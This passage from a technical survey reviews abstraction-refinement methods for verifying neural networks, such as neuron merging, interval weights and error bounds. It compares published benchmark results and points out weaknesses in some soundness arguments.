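Merging may also make neurons stable. An inc neuron gets the largest incoming weights in its group, so it is more likely to be active on the whole region, while a dec neuron gets the smallest, so it is more likely to be inactive there. If this effect is strong, the number of nodes is a poor guide to how hard a merged network is to verify. Elboher and colleagues did not report how many neurons were unstable, so the effect remains a conjecture.

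### Merging to the limit against cautious merging

Elboher and colleagues tested two ways of building the first network before comparing their method with Marabou alone. Merging neurons to the limit was almost always faster than indicator-guided abstraction, which stops merging once a sample input violates the property. The final networks produced by merging to the limit averaged 268.8 nodes. They had expected indicator-guided abstraction to be faster, and suggest that Marabou may solve the coarse queries so easily that the additional refinement rounds hardly matter.

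This makes sense if verification time grows exponentially. If each split doubled the time of the next run, all the earlier runs together would take less time than the last one, so starting from the smallest possible network would at most double the total. Starting with a more accurate network may also keep detail that the proof never needs, and CEGAR-NN can't remove it later because it never merges neurons again after the first run. But if the time grows slowly from one split to the next, hundreds of runs of similar length add up, and starting with a more accurate network saves time.

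In 2022, Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they ran CEGAR-NN on ACAS Xu robustness queries, with 900 queries for each value of δ and a one-hour limit.

| δ | Solved, cautious merging | Solved, merging to the limit | Final hidden neurons, cautious | Final hidden neurons, to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 892 | 884 | 860 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 815 | 731 | 882 | 824 |
| 0.03 | 497 | 368 | 887 | 784 |
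| 0.04 | 327 | 233 | 884 | 684 |

Cautious merging solved more queries at every δ. The shorter time limit may explain part of this, since it leaves less time for a long sequence of rounds. It can't explain all of it, because at δ = 0.01 both variants solved nearly every query, and merging to the limit still took more than twice as long on average (1,373 seconds against 629).

In the last two columns, the average network sizes over the solved queries are more than twice the original 300 hidden neurons. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this to the fourfold rewriting. Even the runs that began with at most 24 hidden neurons ended with at least 684 on average, so they must have split neurons hundreds of times. Whether to merge cautiously therefore seems to depend on the queries, and the 2020 result does not settle the question in general.

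### What a median over jointly solved queries hides

A median over the queries that both programs solved excludes every query on which either timed out. This biases the comparison in opposite directions in the two main experiments of 2020.

The medians leave out at least 23 of the 58 safety queries that abstraction solved, because Marabou alone could not solve them. They therefore cover at most 35 of the 90 queries. Marabou's median of 63,671 seconds is also close to the limit of 72,000, so a longer limit would probably have added slower runs and raised the median.

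Abstraction timed out on 95 of the 900 robustness queries, while Marabou alone timed out on seven. Comparing the two only on the 805 queries that both solved hides these failures. Marabou solved every query that abstraction solved. Abstraction's timeouts took 1,900 hours, compared with 140 hours for Marabou's. Saving 15 seconds on each of the 805 shared queries would have saved less than three and a half hours in total. Abstraction surely saved much more than 15 seconds on some queries, but someone who had to settle all 900 might well have finished sooner without it. A sensible compromise would be to try abstraction briefly and then switch to a direct check.

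The times also cover only the work done inside Marabou. Elboher and colleagues found that searching for pairs to merge took negligible time compared with the verification queries. This is more plausible for queries that take hours than when the median is 0.026 seconds.

Cohen and colleagues show the same effect more clearly in a later comparison between CEGAR-NN and their own extension of it. On the ACAS Xu queries that both solved, CEGAR-NN was faster on 272 and slower on 115. But it timed out on 501 queries, while the extension timed out on 49.

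### How far the later runs agree

CEGAR-NN's success rate varies widely between papers. In the residual reasoning paper, Elboher and colleagues gave it two hours per query, and it timed out on 116 of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries and 9 of 180 safety queries. Cohen and colleagues, from the same research group, used the same processor model and time limit, but CEGAR-NN finished only 397 robustness queries and timed out on 501. The difference probably comes from the choice of queries, CEGAR-NN's settings or the version of Marabou.

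The results of Liu and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with those from 2020. The 2020 median means that Marabou took at most 0.026 seconds on each of at least 403 queries with δ = 0.1. Two years later, on the much smaller regions with δ = 0.04, CEGAR-NN solved at most 327 queries within an hour each. The time limit can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the 2020 queries compared only two advisories at points with a wide gap between them, whereas Liu and colleagues checked whether the classification stayed the same.

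Cohen and colleagues also tested CEGAR-NN on three networks trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with a limit of three days per query. It finished 396 of 664 queries on a network with 144 hidden neurons, 230 of 946 on one with 320, and 595 of 696 on one with 224. The 224-neuron network has 15 hidden layers and the other two have five and six, so the number of neurons alone does not predict success here either.

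None of these later experiments ran Marabou alone on the same queries as CEGAR-NN. The direct evidence that merging and splitting neurons can outperform verifying the full network directly still comes from the 2020 comparison, in which the method solved more of the safety queries but fewer of the robustness queries.

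## Reducing the number and cost of refinement rounds

CEGAR-NN, the loop that merges neurons and splits them again, wastes time in two ways. A coarse first network can need hundreds of splits before a proof succeeds, and after each split the verifier starts its search from scratch, although the new network differs from the last by a single neuron. Several groups have tried to fix one problem or the other since 2022. Many of them compared their methods with CEGAR-NN, which is easier to beat than a verifier that checks the original network directly.

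### Carrying closed branches into the next round

A verifier such as Marabou searches a tree of cases, fixing the state of one ReLU after another, and closes a branch once it has shown that no counterexample fits that branch's assumptions. CEGAR-NN discards the record of closed branches after every run, whereas residual reasoning, which Elboher and colleagues adapted to neural networks in 2022, keeps part of it.

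Suppose the merged network N̄ has an inc neuron t that represents two original neurons, v and w. The verifier shows that no counterexample exists while t is active, and then finds one with t inactive. This counterexample turns out to be spurious, so the loop splits t into v and w, which gives the network N̄′. No counterexample for N̄′ can have both v and w active:

1. Suppose an input x violates the property in N̄′ while v and w are both active.
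2. By the merge rule, the weighted sum that enters t is at least as large as the one that enters v, so t is active at x too.
3. Since N̄(x) ≥ N̄′(x), x also violates the property in N̄.
4. This contradicts the first run, which showed that N̄ has no counterexample with t active.

The verifier stores the result as the clause "v is inactive or w is inactive". If it later assumes that v is active, it can set w to inactive and skip the case where w is active. For dec neurons, if no counterexample exists while the merged neuron is inactive, at least one of the two original neurons must be active.

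Step 2 uses only the fact that v is active, so the merge rule seems to justify the stronger conclusion that neither v nor w can be active. That would leave one of the four combinations to check instead of the three left by the stored clause.

In a real search, the verifier usually closes a branch under several assumptions at once, and the argument works only if they carry over to the new network. Elboher and colleagues therefore let the verifier apply a clause only if it has made the same assumptions about the other neurons in the same layer and in earlier layers. It must also have already fixed every inc neuron in the later layers as active and every dec neuron there as inactive. Merging raises the later inc neurons and lowers the later dec neurons, so only these states are sure to be the same in both networks. This second condition is demanding because it covers every neuron in the later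 layers.

Elboher and colleagues built the method into Marabou and compared it with CEGAR-NN on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, each with a two-hour limit. Timeouts fell from 125 to 102. The new version was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, counting differences of less than five seconds as ties. An average search visited 5.6 states of the tree instead of 7.2, so the clauses had little to remove. The extra code took 82 of the 885 seconds in an average run. The method also has to run inside the verifier, whereas CEGAR-NN can use any sound and complete verifier unmodified.

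### Conflicts from other queries on the same network

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses closed branches across queries about the same network. A conflict is a set of ReLU states that cannot all occur in a counterexample. A conflict that holds for one input region also holds for any region inside it, because the smaller region contains no new inputs. It also still holds if the output condition becomes stricter. A SAT solver, a program for constraints on true-or-false variables, stores the conflicts. During the search, it closes branches that contain a known conflict and deduces the states of further ReLUs.

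One use is in a binary search for the largest δ for which a network is robust at a given input, where each query can inherit the conflicts from all queries with a larger δ. On 1,000 MNIST images, this cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images settled within the time limit from 160 to 185. The gain was larger when the verifier repeatedly halved the input regions of queries it could not solve. On 491 queries from training a network to certify a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

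The soundness proof does not cover successive rounds of an abstraction loop, because it requires both queries to concern the same network. After a split, a neuron named in a conflict may no longer exist, and neurons in later layers may receive different values. This is why residual reasoning needs its extra conditions. Conflict reuse could still help in two cases that Elsaleh and colleagues did not test: within a single round, if the verifier divides the input region while the merged network stays fixed, and in a search for the largest δ, since CEGAR-NN can start from the same merged network for every δ.

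### Raising the threshold together with the output

Merging produces spurious counterexamples because it raises the network's output but leaves the threshold unchanged. CEGARETTE, a method by Cohen and colleagues, therefore raises the threshold too. If the output of the merged network N̄ exceeds that of the original network N by at least d everywhere in the region, then N stays below the threshold c whenever N̄ stays below c + d. The method sets d to max(0, l − u), where l is a computed lower bound on the output of N̄ and u is a computed upper bound on the output of N, and recomputes d after every split.

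In their earlier example, where merging turned 34x into 70x and the threshold was 800, the original output is at most 714 and the merged output is at least 1,400. So d is 1,400 − 714 = 686, and the new threshold is 800 + 686 = 1,486. The merged network's output never reaches this threshold, so the proof succeeds in the first round.

However, the upper bound of 714 is already below 800, so it proves the property without any merged network. In general, raising the threshold in this way cannot prove anything that the bounds on the original network have not already proved. A proof on N̄ with the raised threshold requires the largest output of N̄ to be at most c + l − u. That output is at least l, so the proof can succeed only if u ≤ c, which already proves the property for the original network. Directly bounding the gap between the two networks at each input could prove more than subtracting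 two separate bounds.

CEGARETTE nevertheless finished 851 of 900 ACAS Xu queries, compared with 397 for CEGAR-NN. It also finished more queries on two of three MNIST networks (576 against 396, and 718 against 230), but fewer on the third (529 against 595).

The bounds alone may explain much of this. Cohen and colleagues tried three ways of computing them on ACAS Xu. With the loosest, which passes simple intervals through the layers, CEGARETTE finished 397 queries, the same number as CEGAR-NN. With the two tighter methods, it finished 833 and 851. These results are consistent with the bounds on the original network settling the additional queries, but the paper has no run with bounds alone to confirm this.

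The paper also reports an improvement of 586.25% in refinement steps. This figure is the ratio of the number of queries on which CEGARETTE needed fewer steps (469) to the number on which CEGAR-NN did (80), not the number of steps saved. On ACAS Xu, CEGARETTE needed fewer steps on only two queries and more on 73.

### Freezing neurons and choosing what to restore

Merging two neurons with very different weights can raise the output a lot. NARv, a tool that Liu and colleagues presented in 2022 and described in a journal article in 2024, can also "freeze" a neuron, which means replacing an inc neuron with the highest value it can take in the region, or a dec neuron with the lowest. Freezing never lowers the output. NARv then absorbs the constant into the next layer's biases and removes the neuron. In one of their examples, merging two neurons raises the network's output at a certain input from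 5 to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

Freezing requires bounds on each neuron's value, and recomputing them after every step would be slow. Liu and colleagues prove that bounds computed once, on the original network, are enough. Removing a neuron does not affect earlier layers, so the bounds stay valid if all freezing happens before any merging and proceeds from the last layer to the first. Any sequence of merges and freezes can be rearranged into this order without changing the resulting network.

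At each step NARv picks the neuron with the smallest estimated value, which is the midpoint between its bounds. It then estimates how much accuracy each option would lose:

- For freezing, the estimate is half the distance between the neuron's bounds.
- For merging, it is the sum of the two neurons' estimated values, each multiplied by the relative change in that neuron's incoming weights.

NARv takes the option with the smallest loss and stops when one of its sample inputs violates the property, as CEGAR-NN's cautious variant does.

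To refine the network, NARv undoes merges and freezes in order of a "profit" calculated at the spurious counterexample. The profit of undoing a freeze is the difference between the constant that replaced the neuron and the neuron's true value. For a merge, it is the difference between the sum of the original neurons' values and the merged neuron's value. NARv keeps undoing steps, subject to the dependencies between them, until the counterexample no longer violates the property. It reruns the verifier only after that, so the same counterexample never comes back, whereas it can with CEGAR-NN.

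The profit formula for merges is a crude guide. If two neurons and their merged neuron all have the value 5, the merge introduced no error at that input, but the formula gives a profit of |5 + 5 − 5| = 5.

Liu and colleagues compared NARv with Marabou alone on an MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons and a network with 600 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. They ran 25 queries for each δ on the MNIST network and 12 on the CIFAR-10 network. Each query had a limit of ten hours (36,000 seconds), and the averages count timeouts at that limit.

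| Network | δ | Solved by NARv | Solved by Marabou alone | Average time, NARv | Average time, Marabou alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 100 s | 60 s |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 25 | 22 | 972 s | 7,085 s |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 20 | 7 | 8,057 s | 28,465 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 12 | 12 | 1,582 s | 8,824 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 7 | 0 | 15,242 s | 36,000 s |

This result is better evidence for abstraction than outperforming CEGAR-NN again would be, because the baseline is direct verification. NARv was slower only on the easiest set. Planet, a second complete verifier, solved all the MNIST queries with or without NARv, but NARv reduced Planet's average time by 54% to 78%.

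On ACAS Xu, Liu and colleagues compared NARv only with CEGAR-NN. NARv solved between 881 and 893 of 900 queries at every δ from 0.01 to 0.04, while the number solved by the better CEGAR-NN variant fell from 892 to 327. NARv's final networks had 210 to 271 hidden neurons on average, fewer than the original 300.

### When the counterexample is a poor guide

A spurious counterexample reveals an error in the simplified model at one input, but correcting that error may not be the most useful refinement. *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) found no benefit from using spurious counterexamples to guide refinement. Its verifier keeps every neuron and replaces each unstable ReLU with a triangle that contains its graph. If this coarse analysis is inconclusive, the CEGAR version looks for a spurious counterexample and scores each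 neuron's relevance to the output at that input. It then treats six neurons exactly in a second and final run.

They compared two variants of this with their existing "mixed" method, which also treats six neurons exactly but ignores counterexamples. The mixed method picks one neuron per layer according to the triangles' areas, which it measures after refining the earlier layers.

The test used nine ACAS Xu queries on which the property holds but the coarse analysis had failed. The mixed method proved all nine, in 6 to 15 seconds each. Demarchi and Guidotti ran each CEGAR variant ten times per query because its search for counterexamples is random. One variant succeeded in 58 of 90 runs and the other in 55, and neither clearly saved time. On two queries, both variants failed in every run. Demarchi and Guidotti think the relevance scores fail because they do not reflect how refining one neuron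 changes the triangles in later layers. Nine queries are a small sample, and some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more rounds. But all three methods refined the same number of neurons, so the difference came from which neurons they refined.

### Using attacks to save verifier runs

In most rounds of the loop, the verifier returns a counterexample rather than a proof. Any input that violates the property in the merged network would work equally well, so an adversarial attack, which searches for such inputs quickly, can replace the verifier in many rounds. The verifier still has to run when the attack finds nothing, because the attack cannot prove that no such input exists.

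In *CLEVEREST*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined CEGAR-NN with an attack based on this principle. They report that on ACAS Xu, the combination made the refinement loop significantly faster and reduced its use of formal verification.

An attack can also help to build the first network. CEGAR-NN's cautious variant uses random sample inputs to determine when to stop merging, but these may lie far from any violation and allow too much merging. ARVerifier, the tool presented in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), instead takes its samples from the steps of an attack, which lie closer to the network's decision boundary. It was faster with these samples than with random ones on most queries about two larger MNIST networks.

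ARVerifier merges the most similar pair of neurons first. Its measure of similarity combines the overlap between the two neurons' ranges, the difference between their values on the sample inputs, and the difference between their incoming weights. It also favors merges in later layers, because an error in an early layer tends to grow as it passes through the network. For the same reason, it prioritizes neurons in earlier layers when refining.

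### How much ARVerifier gains over direct verification

Liu, Dong and colleagues ran ARVerifier on top of three complete verifiers and compared each combination with the verifier alone. The test set had 186 ACAS Xu queries and 150 MNIST queries, with a limit of 30 minutes per query.

| Verifier | Solved alone | Solved with ARVerifier | Total time alone | Total time with ARVerifier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
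| α,β-CROWN | 316 | 323 | 39,399 s | 34,826 s | 11.61% |
| Verinet | 302 | 315 | 63,279 s | 51,445 s | 18.70% |
| Marabou | 272 | 288 | 153,893 s | 135,125 s | 12.20% |

These percentages are reductions in the total time over all queries, although the paper's introduction describes them as "up to" figures. Most of the total time comes from timeouts. The numbers are consistent with counting each timeout as 1,800 seconds, so Verinet's 34 timeouts account for 61,200 of its 63,279 seconds. The 18.70% reduction therefore mainly reflects the 13 additional queries that ARVerifier solved, and it would change with a different time limit. On easy queries, ARVerifier only adds work. For the smallest MNIST network with δ = 0.02, Verinet averaged 0.15 seconds alone and 3.21 seconds with ARVerifier.

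The paper also claims efficiency gains of 26.64% and 46.87% over older abstraction tools, with all tools running on Verinet. The introduction matches the first figure to CEGAR-NN and the second to NARv, but the results show the reverse. The two percentages also have different bases. ARVerifier took 46.87% less time than CEGAR-NN, whereas NARv took 26.64% more time than ARVerifier. On the same basis as the CEGAR-NN figure, ARVerifier took 21.0% less time than NARv.

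The older tools look less favorable when compared with Verinet alone, a comparison the paper does not draw. Verinet alone solved 302 queries in 63,279 seconds. With this faster verifier underneath, NARv made little overall difference, solving 306 queries in 65,152 seconds, and CEGAR-NN did worse, solving 301 in 96,826 seconds. On ACAS Xu, the benchmark behind many of the earlier claims, Verinet alone was faster than any of the three abstraction tools.

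ARVerifier's advantage over Verinet comes from the MNIST networks with four and six hidden layers. At δ = 0.02, its first merged network for the six-layer model averaged 1,484 neurons, compared with 1,536 hidden neurons in the original. This reduction of about 3% is unlikely to explain the advantage by itself.

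## Replacing neurons by intervals or bounded errors

One-sided merging requires a property about a single output and a network rewritten into inc and dec neurons. Methods whose reduced network bounds the original's outputs from both sides require neither. They can merge any neurons in the same hidden layer and use one reduced network to check properties about several outputs, but they have to control the error in both directions.

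### Weights that are intervals

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) introduced the interval neural network, whose weights and biases are ranges instead of single numbers. The network is evaluated by picking a number from each range, so one input has many possible outputs. Reducing a network to an interval neural network is sound if the original network's output is always one of the possible outputs for the same input.

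Suppose a group U of neurons merges into one, and so does a group V in the next layer. The edge between the two merged neurons gets the range

[ |U| · min w, |U| · max w ]

where |U| is the number of neurons in U, and the minimum and maximum run over all the original edges from U to V. Four edges with the weights 7, 10, 8 and 11 between two pairs of neurons become one edge with the range [14, 22]. Without the factor |U| the rule would be unsound. Two neurons that each pass on the value 1 with weight 1 contribute 2 to the next layer, while a merged neuron with the same value and weight would contribute only 1.

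The soundness proof gives each merged neuron the average value of its group. If n neurons have non-negative values vᵢ with average v̄, and outgoing weights wᵢ, then Σ wᵢvᵢ = w · v̄ for some w between n · min wᵢ and n · max wᵢ. The ranges on the incoming edges let the merged neuron take any value between the smallest and the largest in its group, including the average. Some choice of values within the ranges therefore reproduces the original calculation exactly.

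Intervals make it safe to merge the two neurons in y = ReLU(3a) − ReLU(a) with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, the earlier example of why arbitrary merging fails. The incoming weight becomes [1, 3] and the outgoing weight 2 · [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. The true output lies between 0 and 2, while the merged network allows any value from −6 to 6, a range six times as wide. One-sided merging could not combine these neurons at all, because one is inc and the other dec.

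The averaging step needs values with the same sign, which ReLUs provide. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal expected the method to extend easily to other activation functions, but Sotoudeh and Thakur showed that it fails for the leaky ReLU. For example, suppose two neurons have the values 1 and −1, and each feeds a different output with weight 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. After the merge, both outgoing weights lie between 0 and 2. Both outputs are then non-negative multiples of the merged neuron's value, so they can't have opposite signs.

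To find the output range, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal translate the interval network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The translation computes each value's smallest contribution by multiplying it by the lower end of the weight range, which is correct only for non-negative values. For an input of −1 and a weight range of [−2, −1], the constraints require the neuron's value to be at least 2 and at most 1. This is impossible, so the solver would discard the input and could miss a violation there. Shifting the inputs before merging so that none is negative avoids the problem.

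They tested the method on an ACAS Xu network with 2 to 32 merged neurons, using 30 random groupings for each number. Gurobi did not finish on the original network. On the reduced networks, its running time rose sharply with the number of merged neurons, while the output range shrank. With two merged neurons, the upper bound varied by a factor of two depending on which neurons were grouped together.

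Interval weights can also become too wide to be useful. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) cites a later interval method that shrinks ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons in total but produces output ranges with radii of up to 10¹⁷.

### Neurons that respond alike on data

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) groups neurons by their behavior instead of at random. It runs sample inputs through the network and records each neuron's values as a list, then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to group neurons with similar lists. It keeps one neuron from each group, leaves that neuron's incoming weights unchanged, and replaces its outgoing weights with the sums of the group's outgoing weights. The result is an ordinary network whose weights are single numbers.

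The method can remove a larger share of neurons from wider networks. Ashok and colleagues trained MNIST networks with six hidden layers and allowed accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point. They could remove 5.7% of the neurons when each layer had 50, 30.2% when it had 200, and 61.7% when it had 1,000.

Clustering misses neurons that are proportional to each other. ReLU(2a) is always twice ReLU(a), but their lists of values are far apart. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) describes LiNNA, a tool that replaces a neuron by a linear combination of others in its layer. If ReLU(2a) has outgoing weight 3 and ReLU(a) has outgoing weight 1, LiNNA can delete the first and give the second the weight 1 + 2 · 3 = 7. In this case the output does not change for any input.

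In general, a removed neuron v is only close to a linear combination Σ αⱼvⱼ of the neurons that stay. LiNNA finds the coefficients αⱼ by least squares on the recorded values, and adds αⱼ times v's outgoing weights to those of vⱼ. Each neuron that stays can help replace many removed ones, so fewer need to stay. LiNNA can choose them by a greedy search or keep the neurons whose values vary most across the samples. On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, the greedy search took 47 seconds on average, while the second method took one second and gave slightly lower accuracy. LiNNA preserved more of this network's accuracy than DeepAbstract at every degree of reduction. On this network and on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, accuracy was fairly stable until LiNNA had removed about 60% of the neurons. This was not the case on CIFAR-10.

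LiNNA also has a refinement step, which restores neurons when the reduced network gives an input a different label from the original. Chau and colleagues found that removing too many neurons and then restoring some gave better accuracy than removing fewer in the first place. They did not connect LiNNA to a verifier, so their results are about accuracy on test images, not proofs.

### When similarity on samples gives a guarantee

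Two neurons can agree on every sample and still differ between the samples. Let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. If the samples are x = 0 and x = 1, both neurons have the value 0 at the first and 1 at the second. Merging them gives an outgoing weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the reduced network outputs 0 everywhere. A verifier would report that y never exceeds 0.4, but the original network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5.

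To transfer a proof to the original network, DeepAbstract widens the reduced network's bounds by the distance between each neuron and the one that represents it. Ashok and colleagues measure that distance on the samples but apply it to every input in a region around an image. The transferred result is a proof only if the distance is no larger anywhere in the region, which measuring it on the samples doesn't guarantee.

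Chau and colleagues' theorem bounds the output error for all inputs in a set X, under the explicit assumption that every removed neuron stays within ε of its replacement on all of X. If X contains only samples, the bound covers only those samples, for which the original network's output can be computed directly. The bound holds for a whole region if a separate calculation establishes ε for every input in it. In their experiments, the error on unseen data stayed close to or below the error on the samples. This is encouraging for typical inputs, but verification must also cover the worst-case input.

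Samples can still help decide which neurons to merge, as long as soundness doesn't depend on them. The rule for interval weights is sound for any grouping, so it would also be sound for groups found by k-means.

### Replacing a neuron by a constant

Ladner and Althoff use bounds that hold for every input in the region. Suppose a neuron's value always lies in [0.9, 1.1], and its only outgoing edge leads to the output with weight 2. Replacing the neuron with the constant 1 changes its value by at most 0.1, so the output changes by at most 2 · 0.1 = 0.2. If the reduced network's output stays at least 0.5 below the unsafe threshold, the original's stays at least 0.3 below it.

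The method stores this error in the next layer's biases. If B is the set of removed neurons, and each has the range [lᵢ, uᵢ] and the weight wᵢ to some neuron in the next layer, that neuron's bias b becomes

b + Σ wᵢ · [lᵢ, uᵢ], with the sum over all i in B.

In the example, the removed neuron adds [1.8, 2.2] to the bias. The argument works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, including sigmoid and tanh, because it uses only the range of the result.

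Ladner and Althoff group neurons into "merge buckets". A neuron belongs to a bucket if its whole range lies within a given tolerance of the bucket's center. The centers can be values where an activation function levels off, such as 0 and 1 for the sigmoid, or they can come from the neurons' own ranges. However, the center does not appear in the formula for the bias. The error depends only on the width of each neuron's range, so a neuron with a narrow range could be removed even if no other neuron had a similar value.

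The replacement loses the dependence between neurons' values. Suppose two identical neurons with the range [0.9, 1.1] feed into the same neuron with weights 2 and −2. Their contributions always cancel, but the replacement adds the interval [−0.4, 0.4] to that neuron's bias, as if the two values could vary independently.

The method computes the ranges one layer ahead with simple interval arithmetic, removes neurons, then runs the more precise and slower analysis on what is left. The user doesn't have to choose the tolerance, because the method starts with a small fraction of neurons to keep and searches for the tolerance that gives it. If the proof fails, the method refines the abstraction without using counterexamples, by keeping a larger fraction and trying again, until it reaches the original network.

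One test measured how the tolerance affects the result on two MNIST networks with six layers of 200 neurons. It used 100 images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.005. "Verified" is relative to the images that the same analysis verifies on the original network.

| Tolerance | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: verified | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.9% | 69% | 55.0% | 76% |
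| 0.01 | 37.0% | 99% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51.5% | 100% | 56.1% | 100% |

The tolerance hardly changes the size of the ReLU network, because most of the removed neurons are inactive on the whole region, so removing them adds no error. A solver that splits cases would never have split these neurons, so the reduction probably saves it less time than one would expect from the neuron count. Ladner and Althoff used a different kind of verifier, which passes a set of values through the layers and takes longer when there are more neurons.

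A network reduced this way is valid only for the input region used to build it and for any region inside that one. Verifiers that repeatedly divide the input region can still use one reduced network for all the parts. On one ACAS Xu property, Ladner and Althoff kept 61.33% of the neurons and cut the verification time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds.

### How errors grow through later layers

In the example with the constant 1, the removed neuron led directly to the output. Suppose it leads to another hidden neuron instead, again with weight 2, and that neuron leads to the output with weight 3. The output can then change by 3 · 0.2 = 0.6, which is more than the margin of 0.5, so the proof no longer carries over.

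For a whole layer, let eₖ be the list of the largest possible errors of the neurons in layer k, |Wₖ| the weights to the next layer with their signs removed, and εₖ₊₁ the new errors from replacing neurons in that layer. Then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ |Wₖ| eₖ + εₖ₊₁

because a ReLU never increases the difference between two values. The table shows the error after each layer if every layer adds a new error of 0.1 and multiplies the old one by a fixed factor.

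| Factor per layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Chau and colleagues bound the accumulated error by b(1 − aᴸ⁻¹)/(1 − a) for a network with L layers, including input and output. The growth factor a depends on the largest weights and the activation function, and b is the new error from each layer after it has passed through the weights. For six layers, the bound is 31b if a = 2 and about 1.9b if a = 0.5. They concede that the bound is not yet very practical.

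Ashok and colleagues give a similar rule for DeepAbstract, but they multiply by the signed weights and take the absolute value afterwards. Positive and negative weights can then cancel in the formula even though the actual errors do not. Their bound for perturbed inputs fails on the network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The product of its weights is 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0, so the bound on the output change is 0, but moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1.

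Their experiment shows how abruptly a proof can fail as errors accumulate. They ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier that is sound but incomplete, on 200 images with an MNIST network that has six layers of 300 neurons.

| Neurons removed | Images with a transferred proof | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| none (direct check) | 197 | 48 min |
| 265 (14.7%) | 195 | 36 min |
| 275 (15.3%) | 190 | 36 min |
| 325 (18.1%) | 63 | 35 min |
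| 350 (19.4%) | 0 | 34 min |

In the last row, DeepPoly still proved the reduced network robust for 196 images, but the error bounds were too wide to transfer any of those proofs. The counts also depend on distances measured on samples, so even the transferred proofs are conditional.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network, the usual design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position of the picture. Its layers can be very large, and verifiers designed for fully connected networks handle them badly. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents CNN-ABS, which removes connections from the convolutional layers so that the simplified problem over-approximates the original, and restores them if this proves too coarse. To be sound, the simplified problem must allow every value that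 a removed connection could have contributed, so it can't just treat the contribution as zero.

Ladner and Althoff call their method the first network reduction to consider convolutional networks explicitly, although CNN-ABS had already applied abstraction to them. Their contribution is to exploit the similarity of neighboring pixels. A patch of sky gives many neurons in the next layer almost the same value, but this value is rarely 0 or 1. In a convolutional sigmoid network, the method merged hardly any neurons when the bucket centers were fixed at 0 and 1, but many when the centers were taken from the neurons' ranges. On three CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers each, it kept about 10% of the neurons on average. Compressing the input image in the same way reduced 784 pixels to an average of 28 values on an MNIST network, and the computation time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

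### A reduced controller with a stated precision

It is also possible to shrink a network by any method at all and measure the error afterwards. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, do this for networks that control a machine. They define the precision ρ of a reduced network Φ̂ as its largest distance from the original Φ on an input set U:

ρ = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ̂(x)‖ over all x in U

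To compute ρ, they build a third network that runs Φ and Φ̂ side by side on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. If Φ̂ has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values on unchanged. A verifier then bounds the combined network's output over U.

The combined network contains the original, so this saves no time for a single query. It can help when a proof has to evaluate the controller many times. Xiang and Shao's example is a cruise control that must keep a safe distance while the car in front brakes. The proof covers three seconds in 300 steps. They replaced a controller that had five layers of 20 neurons with one that had two layers of five neurons, with ρ = 1.0234, and the time to compute all reachable states fell from 12.355 to 1.099 seconds.

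However, the published algorithm widens the reduced controller's output by only ρ/2 in each direction, while the definition requires ρ. If the original always outputs 1 and the reduced network always outputs 0, then ρ = 1, and a margin of 0.5 around 0 does not reach 1. The reported run is therefore not a proof about the original controller. Using the full margin should take about as long, but it would enlarge the set of reachable states, and the proof might fail. The margin is not small here, since the car in front brakes with a control input of 2 on the same scale.

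The precision also holds only on U, so U must contain every input the controller can receive during the run. Ladner and Althoff handle the same restriction by checking it at each step. In a test with a quadrotor, they reduced the controller for a slightly enlarged set of states near the target altitude and switched back to the original network whenever the quadrotor's possible states left that set. The reduced controller could be used for 60% of the remaining evaluations.

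## Keeping every neuron and relaxing its activation

Some forms of abstraction refinement merge or remove neurons. An older form keeps every neuron and connection and simplifies only the activation functions. Pulina and Tacchella, who brought abstraction refinement to neural networks in 2010, worked with sigmoid neurons. A linear constraint solver cannot handle the sigmoid curve directly, so they enclosed the curve in boxes.

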